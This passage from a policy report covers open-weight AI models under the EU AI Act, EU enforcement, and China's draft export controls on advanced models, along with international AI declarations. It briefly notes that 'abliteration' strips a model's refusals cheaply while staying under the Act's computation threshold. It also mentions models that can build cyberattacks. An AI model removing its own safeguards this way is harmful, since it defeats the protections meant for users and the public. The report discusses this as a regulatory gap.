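which is more than 5,000 times too little. The company would have to train K3 on over five trillion tokens to reach the limit. It therefore has no duties as a model provider, though it still has to follow the Act's rules for AI products. If it sold a version for screening job applicants, for example, the stricter rules for high-risk systems would apply from December 2027.

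If the company did cross the limit, it would have to document only its own changes and data. But it would also take on the duties for systemic risk, including safety tests and incident reports.

The amount of computation used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, takes very little computation, so the company could strip out K3's safeguards and stay far below the one-third limit. The Commission could still object that this had significantly changed the systemic risk, because the one-third rule is only indicative. A company that had relied on the number might not expect that objection.

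If Moonshot had clearly excluded the EU when it published K3, the Munich company would instead count as K3's provider as soon as it sold a product containing the model in Europe. It would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, and would presumably also be breaking Moonshot's licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, does not let companies based in the EU use the model, although Europeans may use products that others build with it.

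The law firms might never find out they had bought a Chinese model. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies unwittingly taking on risks by using "open-source" software that relies on Chinese AI. The exemption may make this worse for smaller open models, because their developers don't have to give documentation to the companies that build on them.

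### Who complies

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that turns the duties into specific measures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it by the time the duties began in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported. No major Chinese laboratory was among the first signatories. A developer that doesn't sign can comply in other ways but, according to the guidelines, may face more requests for information.

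The training summaries are a better test, because the law requires them and anyone can look for them. Some time before enforcement began, researchers writing for Tech Policy Press found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. OpenAI and Google had already signed the Code. By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, all three had published at least one. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in total. It graded most of them poorly, typically giving a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. No developer named the websites it had crawled, although the Commission asks for them in its template.

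Only one of the 39 came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab's researchers found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, and they singled out Kimi K3 as a model that should interest the AI Office. Some of these companies' older models, including DeepSeek's R1, are not late, because developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm. The later deadline does not apply to K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026.

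The prospect of fines seems to have led the large American companies to do only the minimum, and to have had little effect in China. But the summary is one of several duties, and a Chinese laboratory may have sent documents to the AI Office without announcing it.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office started gently. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers whose models have systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, including DeepSeek.

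The European Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission chose developers that had published no training summary or had not answered informal questions. Most large Chinese laboratories have published no training summary. The Commission did not name the companies, but Virkkunen said they were located across the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

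A company that ignores two requests risks a fine. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules themselves up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model, demand changes or order its recall. By early December, it had not publicly fined any developer of an open model or recalled such a model.

Much of the Commission's attention has gone to closed models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published in October, describes criticism within Europe that enforcement was slow and understaffed.

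The Commission would find it harder to act against Moonshot than against OpenAI. A Chinese company with few assets in Europe could refuse to pay a fine, so the Commission would probably have to enforce its rules through the websites and cloud companies that distribute K3 in Europe, as MacCarthy proposed for the United States.

This makes a 2025 warning from Özcan and colleagues more pressing. They feared that the Act might lead to rigorous scrutiny of closed models and little oversight of equally capable open ones. The text of the law avoids this by denying the open-source exemption to models with systemic risk. But the imbalance could still arise in enforcement if the developers of closed models cooperate and those of the strongest open models do not.

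### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

European authorities have acted more forcefully against DeepSeek's app, using older laws. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data at once.

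Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek's app was sending users' data to China without the protection that EU law requires. She asked the company in May 2025 to fix this or withdraw the app, and it did neither. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged them to review the report and decide whether to remove the app from their German stores.

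Neither action applies to the downloaded weights, because both concern data that users send to DeepSeek. But data protection law can still apply to the weights. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities jointly advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a company using one should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. In principle, a regulator could use this reasoning against European users of R1.

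DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which had objected that the app did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. The company offered better warnings, and the authority closed the case. Chinese developers may therefore respond to European regulators when they have a service in Europe to protect, which would give regulators more influence over their apps than over their free model files.

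### Is there a Brussels effect?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules far beyond its borders. This can happen when companies that want European customers apply EU rules everywhere because following one standard is cheaper than following several. It can also happen when other governments copy EU laws.

The first route should work well for open weights, since a developer normally publishes one file for the whole world. If Moonshot removed dangerous knowledge from a model to comply with EU rules, users in Brazil would get the safer version too. The training summaries already work this way, because anyone can read them. But the effect depends on developers fearing the loss of European customers, and a laboratory that gives its weights away has fewer of those to lose than OpenAI.

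Companies can also delay releases in the EU or withhold them entirely. Meta did so with about 26% of its releases, the highest rate of any company in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research organisation GovAI. GovAI found that such delays have generally become rarer and suggests that clearer data protection rules may have helped, in which case the AI Act is not their only cause.

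No other major jurisdiction appears to have copied the EU's open-source exemption. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the EU's law in its risk categories and use of a computation threshold, but it has no equivalent exemption. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, covers open and closed models alike. Another California law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, much as the EU does, but this similarity is not clear evidence of copying.

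One reason other countries have not copied the EU's exemption is that few impose duties on model developers, so few need one. Another is that the EU has barely begun to enforce its own rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will affect whether regulators elsewhere take the European approach seriously. If Moonshot ignored the rules without consequences, other governments would have little reason to adopt them.

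The United States has moved in the other direction. The EU and the White House both treat many open models leniently, but the American exemption still applies to the most dangerous models and the EU's does not. Democracies therefore have no shared norm for releasing such models.

### One dependence for another?

Chinese open models appeal to Europeans partly as a way to rely less on American companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that "uncritical adoption" of Chinese models would merely replace one dependence with another. Europe has few alternatives of its own, with only 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity compared with about 75% in the United States.

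The Decoder reports that China's proposal to keep its most sensitive models within the country makes its open models an unreliable alternative for Europe. This concern applies mainly to future versions, because Europeans could keep using the copies they already have.

The think tank wants to use public contracts to build up European suppliers. EU governments spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and some of that could go to open models from Mistral and smaller companies. The think tank opposes a general requirement to buy open or European models because closed ones are still better for many jobs. This position is sensible, since it estimated that Mistral's models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones, at a higher price per token. The estimate predates Mistral Large 4, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still beats Large 4 on all three tests in Amazon's comparison.

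The AI Act complicates this plan. Mistral signed the Code and publishes separate training summaries for its models, while most of its Chinese competitors publish none. If the Commission lets that continue, it puts Europe's main developer of open models at a disadvantage under Europe's own law. If it orders hosts to remove K3, European companies lose easy access to a stronger model than any European developer offers. They would lose less if better European models were available, but the Commission may have to decide before those models exist.

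## China's rules and the international declarations on openness

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Chinese officials have more say over what Europeans and Americans can download than European or American officials do. They could stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model, by law or informal pressure. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that they did not see the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they allowed them. In October 2026, Chinese officials proposed export controls on the most advanced models, with a simple procedure for companies that publish them. Governments have also signed several international declarations on AI, with little visible effect on model releases.

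### Why Beijing supports open models

Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than American ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as the United States, which put it two years behind. Estimates from a United Nations scientific panel suggest a smaller gap. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%. The panel counted only the largest machines, and Liang may have had a reason to emphasize the shortage, since he was speaking to investors who might fund more computing power.

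Publishing a model makes up for some of this shortage. Foreign users run the model on their own chips, and outside developers improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a published model without negotiating with its developer. This helps them compete with Nvidia, whose software most AI developers already know. Liang thinks Nvidia's software advantage is disappearing fast, although he says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. But Moonshot could give Huawei its weights privately, so the needs of Chinese chipmakers don't fully explain why China gives its models to everyone.

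Chinese legal scholars also connect open weights with sovereignty. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that even a closed Chinese model would not fully protect a Chinese bank, because the model's owner could still cut off the bank's access. This risk matters more to a provincial bank than to the army, which no Chinese company is likely to refuse.

Beijing evidently encourages open releases without requiring them, and companies have their own reasons for publishing models or keeping them closed. Zhipu kept its best model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API", meaning its paid online service. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3 Max, its strongest model at the time.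 Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted more income from the paid service.

Another motive is influence abroad, which Zhang has described unusually frankly. He argues that countries that receive open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. This is one professor's hope, not a government plan, and he doesn't explain which rules would spread with a model. DeepSeek's MIT licence imposes almost none. A country might pick up Chinese data formats or testing methods by working with Chinese engineers, but Singapore built on Qwen without adopting Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say.

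### Openness and control in the same speech

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some foreign observers took this as a decision to keep publishing models regardless of the danger, but Webster thinks they misread the speech. Openness was the first of four views on AI that Xi offered. In the second, he called for stronger awareness of risk and for "security and controllability", and he ended by urging better safeguards against losing control of AI.

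The wording about openness also predates today's language models. It comes from China's 2017 AI plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general. The pairing with security is also old. Xi declared in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's main regulation on generative AI gives the two equal weight. An official could quote Xi's speech to justify either allowing a release or stopping one.

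Webster finds it more plausible that Beijing would stop releases because of hacking, if an open model became a serious threat to Chinese companies or public services, than because of fear of dissidents. The models have political restrictions in their weights, and the best ones need expensive hardware. Someone in China who removed the restrictions would still have trouble reaching a large audience without being traced, because internet users have to verify their identity repeatedly and the police watch the large platforms.

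A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a reason not to worry yet. He said that most people cannot run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which can, already has better ones. But criminals could rent the computers they need, and AISI's simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 were cheap. The engineer also has a stake in the question because his company publishes such models.

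### Which models should stay in China?

Several Chinese scholars want different rules for different models, an approach they call tiered governance. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented the most detailed version in May 2026, at a meeting organised by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under this proposal, developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file information with a regulator. More advanced technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls. Developers would normally be barred from publishing core technology that affects national security, or could publish it only within strict limits.

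Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the condition about computer flaws would already rule out the best Chinese releases, since GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Huang's proposal is much stricter than the EU's AI Act, which has no such list.

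While scholars debated, Chinese officials were discussing controls on advanced models with companies, in the same month as Xi's speech. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, summarises a 7 July Reuters report that officials had discussed licences or export limits for these models, possibly including open-weight ones. They had also suggested making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the commerce ministry led the consultations and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part.

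### The draft of 16 October

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

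Across all three fields, the ministries want to prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. The prohibitions would cover AI that writes and alters malicious code. AI that helps people find software flaws would be restricted, so companies would need a licence to export it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibitions would also cover models trained on the country's most sensitive data and agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

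Most of the detail about large models comes from *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) (roughly, "What is this 'Chinese AI ban' about?"), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The post lists some of the thresholds, including more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion parameters, and abilities among the world's top ten. It does not specify whether a model must meet one or all of them. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, reports that models above two trillion parameters would be restricted, which suggests that size alone may be enough.

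This difference determines whether the controls apply to Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 is well above the size limit, and it ranked fourth in the world when Moonshot unveiled it. But with about 104 billion active parameters, it would need some 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, about ten times as many as Moonshot used for K2. If a model has to pass all the thresholds, the controls probably don't apply to K3. Qwen 3.8 is also above the size limit, with 3.5 trillion parameters according to 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*.

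Under the ability threshold, a developer cannot be sure whether its model is in the top ten until people have tested it, and the model will drop out as others improve. The ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but it is hard to base a legal category on a ranking that changes every few weeks.

The draft controls would treat a restricted model differently depending on how the foreign customer gets it. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the differences on the day the draft came out.

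| How a foreign customer would get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a paid online service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version running on a local device | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that the developer publishes later | Simplified procedure, such as an automatic licence |
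| From a copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | May qualify for the simplified procedure |
| As a full installation on the customer's own servers | Licence required |

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants Moonshot's next large model. If the bank uses Moonshot's online service, nobody needs a licence. If Moonshot's engineers install an unpublished model on the bank's servers, Moonshot has to apply for a licence. If Moonshot publishes the weights, it gets a licence almost as soon as it reports the release, and the bank can download the model.

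The ministry would therefore examine a private transfer to one German bank more closely than a public release that anyone, including the Pentagon, could download. This suggests that keeping the technology away from rivals is unlikely to be the only aim. Officials may see open release as a benefit to China and mainly want to catch private transfers, such as a foreign buyer acquiring unpublished technology. The rule would also give companies a reason to publish, since publication would involve less paperwork than a private sale.

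The easy route presumably does not cover prohibited technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could apply for licences to export restricted technologies but could not export prohibited ones at all. A laboratory would then be unable to publish any model trained on China's "core data", however small. It is less clear whether a general model would count as hacking technology. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, can find software flaws and write attack code, but it can also process tax appeals.

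The exclusion for public technology also limits what the hacking rules can do. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that anyone could already download GLM-5.3's weights when the ministries proposed their controls. Beijing cannot recall those copies, so it loses nothing by exempting them.

### Registration, and what has been published since

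One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies have to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. Exports that had already begun must be registered too. The rule covers companies that sell the rights to a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. They have to name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. Companies can supply these details for a contract with one customer, but an open release has no particular recipient and usually no price.

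Within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had completed the registration and gone ahead with open-source release and licensing abroad. The post does not identify the models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company immediately answered questions about it, so the evidence comes from one account with close ties to the state. That account had an obvious reason to publicise two quick successes, since investors were asking whether China was about to restrict such releases.

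Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence, because anyone can check that it is available. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, nineteen days after registration became compulsory and while the draft was still open for public comment. The model is well above the proposed size limit and leads the open models on most public tests. Beijing would have had more reason to stop this release than any other, but the new system did not stop it, whether or not Moonshot had to register.

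### A closing door or a managed opening?

People who see the draft as a first step towards restricting access to Chinese models can point to the July talks. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. In October they created a legal category that would cover such models. Wendy Cutler, a trade-policy analyst quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), saw the proposal as a sign that the US-China trade truce was fragile and warned that Washington might retaliate.

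Yuyuan Tantian presents the draft export controls as managed opening. Most AI technology would remain free to export, and the ministry's explanation dealt more with what it would not control than with what it would. Lawyers who took part in the discussions said the ministries had changed the draft over several months as companies raised concerns. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a German consultancy that specialises in China, cautions that export controls are not usually bans.

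The account also argues more broadly that safety doesn't require a few leading companies to keep control. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so universities and governments everywhere can study a model once its weights are public. This is a fair point about finding problems, but a tester who finds a danger in published weights can only warn people, not fix it.

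The post contrasts Beijing's approach with the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set different rules for different countries. It leaves out that the American rule required no licence for publishing weights. Under the Chinese draft, a laboratory would need a licence to publish the weights of a restricted model, even if the ministry granted it automatically. On paper, China would control open releases more tightly than the United States ever has.

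So far the evidence favours managed opening. The ministries require a licence for open releases but grant it automatically, which is the lightest treatment short of exempting them and much milder than the security assessment Chen proposed for advanced models. The strongest Chinese model came out without any visible obstruction. But if officials became worried about a later model, they could stop granting licences automatically without a new law. A Thai ministry that relies on Qwen therefore has good reason to expect the next version, but less to expect the one after it.

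A refused licence would suggest that China was starting to restrict open releases. So would a wait much longer than Kimi K3's eleven days between a model's appearance online and the publication of its weights. A general slowdown in Chinese releases would be harder to interpret, because the new American limits on access to chips could also cause one. Companies may also stop publishing weights without any pressure from Beijing, in order to earn more from their paid services, as some of Alibaba's managers wanted.

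### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese leaders have also founded an international body through which they can offer AI to other governments. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and is meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. At the same conference, China's main planning agency published an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

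Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. In their account, the bank offered finance and WAICO offers access to models, which poorer countries have already received. This weakens the comparison, because a country had to join the bank to vote in it, but anyone can download Qwen without joining WAICO. WAICO therefore needs to offer its members something that is not already free.

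The October draft contains one such benefit. The ministry promises WAICO members "more convenience and support" for technology exports that they need for training, sharing technology and making rules together. For example, a member government might more easily get permission for Chinese engineers to install an unpublished model on its servers. Two countries asking for the same technology could therefore get different treatment, which fits poorly with Yuyuan Tantian's description of the Chinese rules as non-discriminatory and based on objective technical measures.

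It also gives Zhang's idea of technology that carries rules a more practical form. Yuyuan Tantian expects China to gain more say in how the world governs technology as international bodies recognise or connect to its system. Twenty-nine signatures do not show that this is happening. It would be better evidence if a member adopted China's thresholds, or its distinction between online services and technology transfer, in its own law.

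### What governments have signed

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was the first international meeting on AI at which all 193 member states met with companies, researchers and campaigners. They discussed safety, human rights, the benefits of AI and unequal access to it, but did not negotiate a rule on who may publish a model. The scientific panel that advises the dialogue made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought these would politicise its evidence.

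In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building up their own AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. This difference would make a rule on openness hard to agree, because governments that want capacity have a strong reason to welcome open models, while groups that put safety first may want the models tested before anyone publishes them. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues organised on 23 July, some participants complained that the discussion in Geneva had been abstract. The dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027, and its present mandate ends with that meeting.

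The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of India's AI summit in February 2026. The declaration is voluntary and says open-source applications can help AI spread "where appropriate", a qualifier that lets governments sign it whatever their policy on openness. Both countries also signed the Chengdu Statement in July, at a meeting of digital and AI ministers under APEC, the forum of 21 Pacific economies. APEC works by consensus and its commitments are not binding, so neither country had to change a law to sign.

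The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November, has fewer supporters and is more specific. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, a report in The Next Web, describes promises of outside testing, again "where appropriate", and of shared warnings about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. China, whose laboratories publish the strongest open models, did not sign, nor did the United States, Meta or Google.

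In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of using AI for growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Ten new members joined the initiative, including Kazakhstan. Its national language model was built with direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI, so membership has evidently not required countries to use American models.

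### Have the signatures changed anything?

These declarations appear to have caused few, if any, national rules on open models. The United States endorsed the Indian declaration in February and cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June. The models were still offline two weeks later, when US partners met in Washington for the Pax Silica summit. In August the White House left open models out of its testing framework, but American companies' lobbying for lenient treatment explains that decision better than any international declaration does.

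The Chinese timing looks similar, since officials began preparing the October draft in the first half of the year, before the meetings in Geneva and Chengdu, according to Yuyuan Tantian. When the ministry cites foreign practice as a reason for the controls, it refers to other countries' export rules, not to shared principles on openness.

Laboratories have not visibly changed their releases because of the declarations either. Before the Paris Call existed, Mistral gave outside testers about three weeks with Large 4, and Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro. A release norm might require steps like these, but both companies took them for their own reasons. The call could still matter if it led other developers to do the same, but a few weeks is too short to tell.

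WAICO is the partial exception, because the Chinese draft would give countries that join easier access to some technology. This would change how China treats its partners, but not the partners' own rules for publishing models.

An arrangement between the two main rivals, the United States and China, may prove more useful than the larger declarations. In September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. If criminals used a Chinese open model to attack American hospitals, officials in Washington could at least quickly ask Beijing what the model's developer knew about it.
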